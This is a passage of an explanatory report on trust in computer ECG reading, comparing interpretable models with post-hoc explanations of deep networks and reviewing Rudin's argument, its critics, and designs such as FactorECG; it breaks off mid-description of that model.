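# Interpretable ECG models and post-hoc explanations of deep networks as grounds for clinicians' trust

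## How computers read ECGs and what trust in them can rest on

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The test is cheap, quick and painless, and doctors use it to find abnormal rhythms, heart attacks and problems with how electrical signals travel through the heart. *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms* puts the number of recordings at around 300 million a year, more than cardiologists can easily report on. Most modern ECG machines have software that prints a preliminary reading beside the trace.

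For decades that software measured the waves and applied written rules. More recently, researchers have trained deep neural networks, mathematical functions with very many adjustable weights, to diagnose from the trace without written rules. The networks are accurate, but a doctor cannot follow how they reach a result, and researchers disagree about what should persuade a doctor to rely on one. Some want models whose reasoning a person can read directly. Others keep the network and explain each result afterwards. A third group would base trust on clinical testing.

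### The twelve-lead ECG

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the limbs and chest and lasts about ten seconds. The machine derives twelve leads from these electrodes. A lead is a voltage between two points, plotted against time, and each shows the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. Six leads (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) come from the limbs and six (V1 to V6) from the chest.

A normal heartbeat starts in the sinus node, the heart's natural pacemaker. The impulse spreads through the atria, the two upper chambers, and appears on the ECG as a small bump, the P wave. It then passes through the atrioventricular (AV) node to the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. Their activation produces a tall spike, the QRS complex, and their electrical recovery produces the T wave. Doctors read the shapes of these waves and the times between them.

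| Part of the trace | What it reflects | Usual adult finding |
|---|---|---|
| P wave | Activation of the atria | Shorter than 80 milliseconds (ms) |
| PR interval | Time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex | 120 to 200 ms |
| QRS complex | Activation of the ventricles | 80 to 100 ms |
| ST segment | The stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave | Flat; a heart attack can raise or lower it |
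| T wave | Recovery of the ventricles | Upright in most leads |
| QT interval | Time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave | Under 440 ms after correction for heart rate |

This report uses atrial fibrillation and first-degree AV block as recurring examples. In atrial fibrillation the atria have no orderly beat, so the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals. In first-degree AV block every impulse reaches the ventricles, but slowly, and the PR interval is longer than 200 ms. At the usual paper speed 200 ms spans five millimetres, so a doctor can confirm the diagnosis by measuring the interval with a ruler.

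Many programs condense the recording into a median beat, one representative heartbeat for each lead. *Validation of a novel semi-automated ECG quantification tool, applied to a cardio-oncology* describes software that removes extra beats arising in the ventricles, aligns the rest on the peak of the QRS complex and takes the median voltage at each instant. The resulting composite has less noise than any single beat, which makes intervals easier to measure, but it loses changes from one beat to the next. In a patient with atrial fibrillation, for example, the median beat still lacks a P wave but doesn't show the irregular rhythm.

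### Reading by measurement and rule

*Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a statement from American cardiology societies, divides automated reading into five steps. First, the machine records and filters the signal. Second, it finds the beats, separates the dominant kind from stray ones and forms an average or median beat for each lead. Third, it marks where each wave begins and ends. Fourth, it measures heights and intervals. Fifth, it makes a diagnosis, using either rules that encode experts' experience or a statistical formula. Two commercial programs that follow this scheme, the University of Glasgow program and GE Healthcare's Marquette 12SL, run in millions of devices, according to *PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* (Strodthoff, Mehari and colleagues, 2023).

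The rule for first-degree AV block is simple. The program measures the PR interval and makes the diagnosis if it exceeds 200 ms (Sau and Ng, 2023, *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*). A doctor who doubts the result can measure the same interval, and will find the mistake if the program misplaced the start of the P wave.

GE publishes the decision rules of its 12SL program in a manual for physicians, but Strodthoff and colleagues note that the code for extracting measurements is closed in both commercial programs. Kligfield and colleagues warn that different makers' programs can measure the same ECG differently enough to change the diagnosis, and say that a physician must still check the computer's reading.

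Machine learning on named measurements falls between written rules and deep networks. A person picks the inputs, such as the PR interval and QRS duration, and an algorithm learns from labelled examples how to combine them. The resulting model may still be hard to understand. A doctor can follow one short decision tree but can hardly follow a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of trees.

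### Reading by neural network

A deep network works directly from the voltages, without the measuring step. At 500 samples a second, a ten-second recording holds 5,000 numbers per lead. Most ECG networks so far have been convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters along the trace, each of which responds to a particular local shape.

The network in Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, a study from University Medical Center Utrecht, is a typical case. It takes the median beat in eight leads, since the other four follow by arithmetic from leads I and II. Each filter in the first layer covers seven consecutive samples, or about 14 ms. In outline, its output at time t is

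h(t) = max(0, b + Σ w(l, k) · x(l, t + k))

where x(l, t + k) is the voltage in lead l at a given sample, w holds the filter's weights, b is an offset, and the sum runs over the eight leads and seven samples. One such filter has 56 weights. The network stacks 22 convolutional layers, each working on the output of the layer before. Every two layers it halves the resolution in time and doubles the number of channels, so later filters cover longer stretches of the heartbeat and can respond to combinations of shapes.

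A network's weights start at random values. A training procedure then compares the network's output with the correct label for each ECG and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Arends and colleagues had 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients and trained separate networks for nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and first-degree AV block. The labels came from the rule-based 12SL program, or from a physician where one had corrected it. The networks therefore largely learned to reproduce the program's diagnoses by their own method.

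For first-degree AV block, a rule-based program gives the doctor a PR interval and a threshold, while a network gives a number between 0 and 1. The doctor cannot tell from that number whether the network's filters together measure the PR interval or respond to something else that tends to accompany a long one.

Newer designs have not made this easier. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) describes a shift towards transformers, which relate distant parts of a recording to one another, and foundation models, which learn general patterns from unlabelled ECGs before researchers adapt them to a task. One foundation model, ECG-FM, has 90.9 million parameters.

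### Conditions that a doctor cannot see on the trace

Much of the interest in deep networks comes from conditions that a human reader cannot diagnose from an ECG. To train a network to detect one, researchers take the label from another test. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) traces the start of this work to a 2019 study in which Attia and colleagues paired ECGs with echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. They trained a network to detect a left ventricular ejection fraction of 35% or less. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat, and a low value means the heart is pumping weakly. The network was developed on over 44,000 patients and tested on more than 52,000. It found 86.3% of the patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less and correctly cleared 85.7% of the others.

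Networks have since flagged patients at risk of atrial fibrillation from ECGs with a normal rhythm. They have also detected high blood potassium, which can be dangerous without causing the textbook ECG changes. Sau and Ng explain that such results are possible because a network derives its features from the whole signal and can use features that people have never described.

When a network reports atrial fibrillation, a doctor can check the result by looking for P waves on the ECG. Doctors have no comparable sign to look for if the network reports a weakly pumping heart, so they have to check that result with an echocardiogram.

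### How researchers score a model

Most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain it by pairing every patient who has the condition with every patient who does not. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the patient with the condition. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Attia's network reached 0.93, so it ranked about 93 pairs in 100 correctly.

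AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would make even the sickest patients appear safe but would not change the AUROC. They also reject the idea of an AUROC threshold for calling a model useful, because usefulness depends on the harm of a missed case compared with that of a false alarm.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients have a weak pump. At its sensitivity and specificity, Attia's network would flag about 17 of them, along with about 140 patients whose hearts pump normally. Only about one alarm in nine would be correct, even though the model's AUROC is 0.93. That may be acceptable if the next step is a harmless scan, but not if it is a risky drug.

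### Interpretable models, explanations and faithfulness

A model is interpretable if a person can directly read and check how it gets from input to output, as with a short list of rules or a linear formula over named measurements. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards.

Post-hoc explanations in ECG research usually come from attribution methods, which score each point of the input by its importance to the output. Software then colours the trace by score to make a heat map. Other forms of explanation include counterfactuals, prototypes and latent factors. A counterfactual is an altered ECG that would change the model's output, such as the same beat with a shorter PR interval. A prototype is a stored example ECG that the model compares with a new one. Latent factors are a small set of numbers into which some systems compress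 the ECG, and these systems show what each factor controls.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Writers on explanation often confuse the two. For example, a heat map for atrial fibrillation might highlight the place where the P wave should be. A cardiologist would find this plausible, since the missing P wave is what a cardiologist would cite. But if the network relied on the shape of the QRS complex, the map is unfaithful, and the cardiologist could not tell this from the map alone.

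Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that neither human ratings nor better performance by users can test faithfulness. They give the example of an invented text classifier whose heat map highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the maps full of punctuation and would make better decisions, although no map reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models described as interpretable by design, and say that this description also needs checking. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and would rather measure how faithful explanations are for different models and inputs.

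### Trust and warranted trust

Doctors can trust a bad model or distrust a good one, so *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the model. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The paper's test is whether trust would fall if the model got worse. A doctor who relies on a program because its screen looks polished would trust it just as much if it got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the program is good.

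A clinician's trust in a model is warranted when there is evidence that the model is right in the cases where the clinician relies on it. The evidence has to cover those cases because a model can do well on average and badly on some group of patients. Following a model's advice when it is wrong is over-reliance. Ignoring a good model also does harm, because the clinician misses diagnoses they could have made.

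Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues name two sources of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands the model's real reasoning and finds that it agrees with good reasoning, much as a physician earns trust by citing sound studies for a decision. Extrinsic trust rests on tested behaviour, like trust in a physician with a long record of correct diagnoses, and is only as good as the match between the test cases and future patients. Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations are both meant to support intrinsic trust, while those who put clinical testing first are asking for extrinsic trust.

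Intrinsic trust requires users to already have a view of what sound reasoning would be. Cardiologists have such a view for diagnosing atrial fibrillation and first-degree AV block from an ECG. They have much less to go on when the task is to detect a heart that pumps weakly, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model's reasoning might give them little basis for judging it.

Asking doctors whether they trust a model cannot show whether their trust is warranted. To test this, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues suggest measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change shows how much trust depends on the model's quality.

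### Three layers of evidence

In *From signal to bedside*, a short commentary on the Utrecht study by Arends and colleagues, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) propose that evidence about explainable medical AI should cover how well the model predicts, how faithfully explanations reflect its workings, and how the explanations affect clinical decisions. They consider the study a rigorous examination of faithfulness but object that it leaves clinical decisions largely unexplored. They suggest a randomized reader study in which some clinicians see only the model's prediction and others also see an explanation. Researchers would then compare diagnostic accuracy, how well confidence matches correctness, and how often clinicians override the model's errors.

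The scheme is a proposal, but it sorts the available research well because success in one layer does not guarantee success in the next. The heat maps for an accurate network can be unfaithful. A faithful explanation may not change a hurried doctor's decision, and the invented text classifier example shows that an unfaithful explanation could improve decisions.

| Kind of study | What researchers measure | Layer it can reach |
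|---|---|---|
| Accuracy comparison on stored ECGs | Match between the model's output and the reference diagnosis | Predictor performance |
| Computational test of explanations | Whether the explanation tracks changes in the model, and whether altering the highlighted signal alters the output | Explanation faithfulness |
| Interviews and ratings | What clinicians find clear, useful or convincing | None directly; they record plausibility and felt trust |
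| Controlled experiment with and without explanations | Clinicians' accuracy, confidence and response to wrong advice | Clinical decisions, under test conditions |
| Hospital trial against usual care | Diagnoses, further tests, treatment and patients' outcomes | Clinical decisions, for the tool as a whole |

An older classification explains why few studies extend to clinical decisions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no human subjects and is the simplest to carry out. Human-grounded evaluation has people perform a simplified task. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives an example of the third kind, application-grounded evaluation, in which doctors make real diagnoses with the system's help and researchers compare the results with a reasonable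 baseline. Such studies need scarce experts and a good deal of their time.

Even a large trial may not show what an explanation adds. The EAGLE trial, which Sau and Ng describe as the first randomized trial of AI-read ECGs against usual care, gave some of its 120 primary care teams a network's assessment of the heart's pumping function. Comparing those teams with the rest measures the effect of the assessment. To measure the effect of an explanation, a trial would need to give one group of clinicians the assessment alone and another group the assessment with its explanation.

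## The argument for interpretable models and the replies to it

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that hospitals, courts and other users should stop attaching explanations to black boxes and use readable models instead. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019, and much of the later medical debate is a response to it. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep ECG networks meet the first condition, and the closed measuring code in commercial ECG programs meets the second, even if the method inside is simple.

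The argument has four steps, and two of them depend on evidence.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A post-hoc explanation must differ from the model on some inputs, or it would be the model | Logical |
| An explanation that is sometimes wrong misleads the people who use it | Empirical; it depends on how users respond |
| An interpretable model is often as accurate as a black box | Empirical; the answer can differ from task to task |
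| High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models | A value judgement that relies on the other three |

### Why an explanation cannot match the model everywhere

Rudin treats a post-hoc explanation as a second model that approximates the network. If the explanation gave the same output as the network for every possible ECG, a hospital could use the explanation and discard the network. So if the network is too complicated to read and the explanation is not, their outputs must differ for at least one ECG.

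*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that an explanation simpler than the model it explains must differ from the model on at least one input. Rao measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If a simpler explanation matched the model on every input, its shortest program would also compute the model and would be shorter than the model's own shortest program, which is impossible. Rao also shows that, for functions whose output cannot change abruptly, the complexity an explanation needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An eight-lead, ten-second ECG sampled 500 times a second has 40,000 inputs, while a table of named measurements may have a dozen.

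The theorem does not establish how many inputs the two differ on, or whether those inputs occur in patients. Rao finds that a local explanation, which covers only cases close to a given one, can be much simpler than the model and still accurate in its region. Around an ECG with a QRS duration of 150 ms, for example, a straight line might describe the network's response to small changes well, even if the same line fails at 90 ms. But the doctor needs to know how far the region extends. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that users can deduce nothing from current local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model's function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

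Two models can also produce the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other inputs that are correlated with race. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores fairly well while misrepresenting how COMPAS produces them.

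Heat maps need a separate argument because, unlike a second model, they make no diagnosis that could disagree with the network's. Rudin objects that they leave too much out, since they show which parts of an input a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute. On an ECG, a highlighted QRS complex would be equally consistent with a network that responds to the complex's duration and one that responds to its height.

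### Whether a partly wrong explanation misleads

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, giving the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. It misdescribes the model in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and the user cannot tell which 100. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

That claim is stronger than the arithmetic supports. Doctors use blood tests that are wrong in more than a tenth of cases, because they know roughly how often the tests fail and can order another. Heat maps are harder to judge because researchers have no agreed reference for counting their errors. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but accept that the lack of a reference is a real barrier.

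The harm a wrong explanation does also depends on how the doctor uses it. A doctor who glances at the heat map and then measures the PR interval loses a few seconds, but one who accepts a false alarm because the map looked right has been misled in the way Rudin fears. Only experiments with clinicians can show how common each response is.

### Whether readable models are as accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it led the team to find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. On data from one Florida county, three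 rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a criminal justice tool with more than 130 inputs.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. For many datasets, many different models come close to the best achievable accuracy, and Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The argument makes a readable and accurate model likely but does not guarantee one, and finding it can be computationally hard.

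In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) has since tied the claim more closely to noise. A problem is noisy if two cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Noise makes complex models perform worse on new data, which pushes analysts towards simpler ones. It also makes more models look equally good. Rudin says that very complex networks dominate problems without such noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph, but have made no such gains on noisy ones.

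ECG tasks fit this division poorly. Diagnosing first-degree AV block involves almost no noise, since the trace settles the diagnosis, but a single named measurement is enough to make it. Predicting whether a patient will die within five years is very noisy, which should favour simple models. Yet the input is a waveform, and a table of standard measurements may omit the informative part. Rudin's theory cannot settle whether it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey that sets out Rudin's position, adds that the accuracy claim "must be tested, not assumed". Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) tested it on ECGs in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* and found that the interpretable models performed worse.

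### What Rudin would require

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would let organisations deploy a black box but require them to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Either rule would put the burden of proof on the seller of the black box.

The stronger rule is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It would forbid using a network to detect first-degree AV block if a PR threshold worked as well, but it would allow a network that detects a weakly pumping heart unless someone built an interpretable model of equal accuracy. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks may need a complete black box, but had not encountered one in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. The rule does not cover cases where the interpretable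 model is slightly worse, and most of the medical disagreement is about those cases.

### A readable formula at work

An invented example shows what a clinician gains from a readable model. Suppose that a hospital estimates the chance that a patient's heart pumps weakly with this formula, whose numbers come from no study:

log-odds = −3 + 0.04 × (QRS duration − 100 ms) + 1.5 if the recording comes from intensive care

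The probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). A patient in intensive care with a QRS duration of 150 ms has log-odds of −3 + 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62. Without the last term, the log-odds are −1 and the probability is 0.27.

A clinician can see that the ward alone more than doubles the estimate, and can object. The 1.5 presumably reflects how ill the intensive care patients in the training data were. If this patient is in intensive care only for a night's observation after routine surgery, the clinician may prefer the 0.27 that the formula gives for the same QRS duration elsewhere in the hospital. Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions often know something relevant that is not in the database, and that with a black box they cannot tell how far to adjust the result.

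A network can have the same fault without showing it. Rudin cites a study by Zech and colleagues, whose network for chest X-rays had picked up the word "portable" on the images. The word describes the X-ray equipment, not the lungs. An ECG network that receives only voltages is not given the patient's ward, but it could learn to recognise electrical interference typical of intensive care, and no single weight in the network would reveal that it had.

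### Where readability runs out

The formula is easy to read partly because it has only two inputs, which measure different things. Suppose that the developer adds a second version of the QRS duration, measured in lead V5 alone, and that in the training data it almost always equals the overall duration. These two expressions then fit the data equally well:

0.04 × (overall QRS − 100)

0.10 × (overall QRS − 100) − 0.06 × (V5 QRS − 100)

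Both expressions equal 2 when both measurements are 150 ms. But a clinician who reads the second expression will conclude that a longer QRS complex in V5 lowers the risk, when the negative coefficient is only an accident of the fit. The expressions also give different probabilities when the two measurements differ. For a patient outside intensive care with 150 ms overall and 140 ms in V5, the first leads to a probability of 0.27 and the second to 0.40. Each coefficient accurately describes what the model computes, but the negative one is a poor guide to how the heart works.

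This is a drawback of the Rashomon set, since equally accurate models can describe the same patients differently. Rudin regards the choice as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes sense to them, which here would be the formula with one QRS duration. But if they choose a model partly because it agrees with them, that agreement is not much evidence that the model is right.

Length is another limit. Rudin cites the psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Nobody can hold a formula with 200 terms in mind, although each term is as plain as those above. Rudin's remedy is to make the training procedure charge for every term. It minimises

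share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of terms

With λ set to 0.01, a term stays in the model only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. The developer chooses λ and so decides how much training accuracy to give up for a shorter model.

A short, sensible formula can also be wrong. If the software misplaces the end of the QRS complex and reports 150 ms where the true duration is 130 ms, the estimate outside intensive care rises from 0.14 to 0.27. Jia, Zhu and Lv (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, note that models built on measured features are vulnerable to such errors in children's noisy ECGs. Measuring the complex again will reveal this error, but it will not show whether 0.04 is the right weight, or whether a weight learned in one hospital works in another. To check the weight, the hospital has to compare the formula's predictions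 with echocardiogram results.

### Validation before explanation

Rudin and the developers of post-hoc methods agree that a doctor who can see why a model gave a result can judge it better. In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam disputed this for the explanations then available. As Cinà and colleagues report the argument, explanations can be useful for describing how a model behaves in general but not for deciding about one patient. The user often cannot tell whether a single explanation is sensible, and falls back on intuition instead.

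Ghassemi and colleagues also distinguish explaining an output from justifying it. Suppose a network reports atrial fibrillation because interference has hidden the P waves. A perfectly faithful explanation would show the doctor that the network based its answer on finding no P waves, but the answer would still be wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) points out that this limits explanations of every kind, so it also counts against Rudin's readable models. Doctors can see the reasons behind the intensive care formula's output, but those reasons may be bad.

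Ghassemi and colleagues argue that trust should rest on thorough validation, and that a convincing explanation is no substitute for validation. Trust with this basis is called extrinsic trust. McCoy and colleagues made a similar case in the same year.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection about single patients applies mainly to data such as images, where a single pixel means nothing. When software highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor cannot know that the model has recognised a kidney. A patient's glucose level, by contrast, has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it should matter. By this reasoning, the objection still applies to ECG heat maps, because a single voltage means as little as a single pixel, but it is weaker against explanations that use named measurements such as the PR interval. Bhardwaj and colleagues add that a heat map might anchor a cardiologist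 to the model's answer.

Cinà and colleagues argue that hospitals need not choose between validation and explanation, since they can demand both. They add that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. Explanations could save some of that effort by exposing clinically implausible models before a trial begins. These are good reasons to explain a model during development, but they do not show that a doctor at the bedside needs the explanation once the model has passed its trials.

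### Medicine without known mechanisms

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that the demand for explanation holds computers to a standard that medicine itself does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Clinicians' judgement is also often opaque, because experienced doctors cannot always say what led them to a conclusion.

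London also argues that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. To London, this history suggests that when causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing deserves more trust than a good explanation of why something should work.

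Preferring simpler models can therefore lead to more deaths if they are less accurate. Suppose a readable model found 80% of patients with weakly pumping hearts, against 86.3% for Attia's network, with no fewer false alarms. If 2,000 of 100,000 patients had weak hearts, the readable model would miss about 126 more of them than the network would. London thinks that anyone who prefers the readable model should explain to those patients what they get in return.

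London also doubts that readable models are as safe as they look. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved them. Caruana and colleagues preferred a transparent model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, which is all its data could show, and would have been wrong only as a guide to who needs treatment. The intensive care term in the invented formula has the same ambiguity. It may help predict which patients have weak hearts under the hospital's present admission policy, so a clinician who removes it on sight could make the predictions worse.

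People who can read a model may thus be tempted to treat its associations as causes. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, similarly warns that a post-hoc attribution identifies what contributed to the output but does not by itself establish a cause or an effective treatment. London's remedy is to limit each system to the tasks researchers have tested it on, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

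Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misleading. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail. They argue that AI is closer to such a machine than to a pill, since a model may rely on spurious correlations and can become unreliable when its input data change. An ECG network, unlike a drug, might stop working when a hospital buys new equipment. Other critics of London observe that accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on the output properly, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could still do more good. That is possible, but it is a claim about doctors' behaviour, which a model's readability alone does not establish.

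### The defence of post-hoc explanations

Post-hoc methods are most clearly useful during development. Rudin concedes that an explanation would have exposed the "portable" fault in the X-ray network, just as an interpretable model would. A developer can look through thousands of heat maps for a suspicious pattern, then test it by removing the suspect signal. This search can succeed even if individual maps are unreliable. A clinician, however, sees one map for one patient and has no time to experiment. Even developers cannot count on success. Hatherley and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that explanations may fail to reveal spurious correlations.

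Hatherley and colleagues make the fullest recent case for giving explanations to clinicians as well. They accept that post-hoc explanations do not reproduce a network's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful, because scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, quotes the example of the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly but still helps people understand how gases behave. An inexact explanation could likewise give a doctor what Hatherley and colleagues call functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output would change if the input did. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved users' predictions of this kind.

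Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure and low temperature because they have compared it with real gases, but a doctor who receives a heat map seldom has a similar account of where the map fails. An inexact explanation with known limits would avoid much of Rudin's criticism and come closer to providing the extra information that *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* requires.

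Hatherley and colleagues also ask why software should meet a higher standard than human experts do. Experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and others rely on them anyway. But doctors also know a colleague's training and record, which is closer to the evidence that Ghassemi and London want. Hatherley and colleagues partly address this by proposing to supplement each explanation with information about how the developer built the system, which data it used, how reliable the system is and which cases it handles badly.

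They acknowledge studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, but cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate at finding lung lesions. To reduce over-reliance, they suggest that software could require doctors to record their own reading before seeing the model's answer, or make them wait thirty seconds for it. These measures do not make the explanation any more faithful, and they depend on the doctor using the delay to look at the ECG.

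## How interpretable ECG models work

Rudin's rule applies only where someone has built a readable model to compare with the network. Researchers have tried five main designs for ECGs. Their developers usually call them "inherently interpretable" or "explainable by design", but these terms cover very different things.

| Design | What a clinician can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and formulas over measurements | Every threshold or weight | Sometimes the software that finds the waves |
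| Latent factors | A redrawn heartbeat for each factor, and sometimes its weight | How the network turns an ECG into factors |
| Prototypes | The stored ECG that the new one resembles, and a score | What the resemblance consists of |
| A separate linear model for each ECG | How much each stretch of the trace adds to the result | How the network chose the weights |
| Named findings | Which findings the model reports, and how they add up | How the network detected each finding |

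### Rules and formulas over measurements

In left bundle branch block, the electrical impulse reaches the left ventricle late because its usual path is blocked, and the QRS complex widens. Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification*, give these signs of it:

- a QRS duration of more than 120 ms
- a broad R wave (the upward part of the QRS complex) with a single peak in leads I, V5 and V6
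- no Q wave (a downward dip before the R wave) in V5 or V6

A program that uses the rule checks the measurements against each condition and makes the diagnosis if all three hold. If a patient has a QRS duration of 145 ms and the required R waves but a small Q wave in V6, the program rejects the diagnosis, and the doctor can see which condition failed. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026), a test for AI systems that interpret ECGs, breaks the same diagnosis into similar steps. The system must choose a criterion, determine whether the recording meets it, identify the leads and waves concerned, and then determine whether the findings so far are enough for a diagnosis.

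Written rules also let a cardiologist see where two sets of criteria differ and object to one of them. The benchmark's criteria for left bundle branch block include a notch in the R wave. *ECG-R1* (2026) gives a language model a reading protocol that starts from the same 120 ms threshold but then has it check lead V1, where a single downward wave indicates left bundle branch block and a second upward peak indicates right bundle branch block.

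An additive model is slightly more flexible than a linear formula, because each measurement gets its own curve instead of a single weight:

score = b + f₁(heart rate) + f₂(PR interval) + f₃(QRS duration) + …

A U-shaped f₁ can represent very slow and very fast heart rates as both worrying, which a straight line cannot do. The clinician reads the patient's value for each measurement from its graph and adds up the values.

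Some formulas are too long to read. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* used ridge regression, a form of linear model, on 555 ECG measurements as a baseline for a deep network. Ridge regression shrinks the weights by penalising the sum of their squares, but it rarely makes one exactly zero, so the formula usually keeps every term.

The way these models measure the trace can stay hidden. A cardiologist easily understands "broad" and "single peak", but a program needs a numerical definition of each, which may be in closed code or a deep network. *Explainable electrocardiogram interpretation using deep learning–based semantic segmentation* (2026) trained a deep network to assign the parts of each lead to 20 waveform and rhythm classes. Rules that run on its output depend on a network nobody can read, but the output is a set of marks on the trace, so a doctor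 can see whether the mark for the start of the P wave is in the right place. It is fair to call this design "interpretable" as long as the list of terms is short and the software shows its marks.

### FactorECG: a heartbeat in 21 numbers

Standard ECG measurements may miss useful information in the shape of the waves. Van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022), in *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*, instead used neural networks to learn measurements from the ECGs themselves. In their system, FactorECG, a convolutional network called the encoder compresses the 12-lead median beat into 32 latent factors, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the beat from those factors alone. The Utrecht team trained both networks on 1,144,331 ECGs from 251,473 patients, without diagnosis labels.

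FactorECG is a variational autoencoder, which means that the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each factor instead of a single value. The decoder works from a random draw within that spread. In its standard form, training minimises

redrawing error + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

where the redrawing error is the squared difference between the original and redrawn beats, and the sum runs over the 32 factors. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a charge for information. A factor that has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every patient reveals nothing about anyone and costs nothing. If the encoder reports a mean of 2 with a spread of 0.1, it has said something precise about this patient, and the charge is about 3.8. The network will pay that only if the factor reduces the redrawing error by more. The setting β fixes the price, and a high price pushes the network towards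 factors that vary independently of one another.

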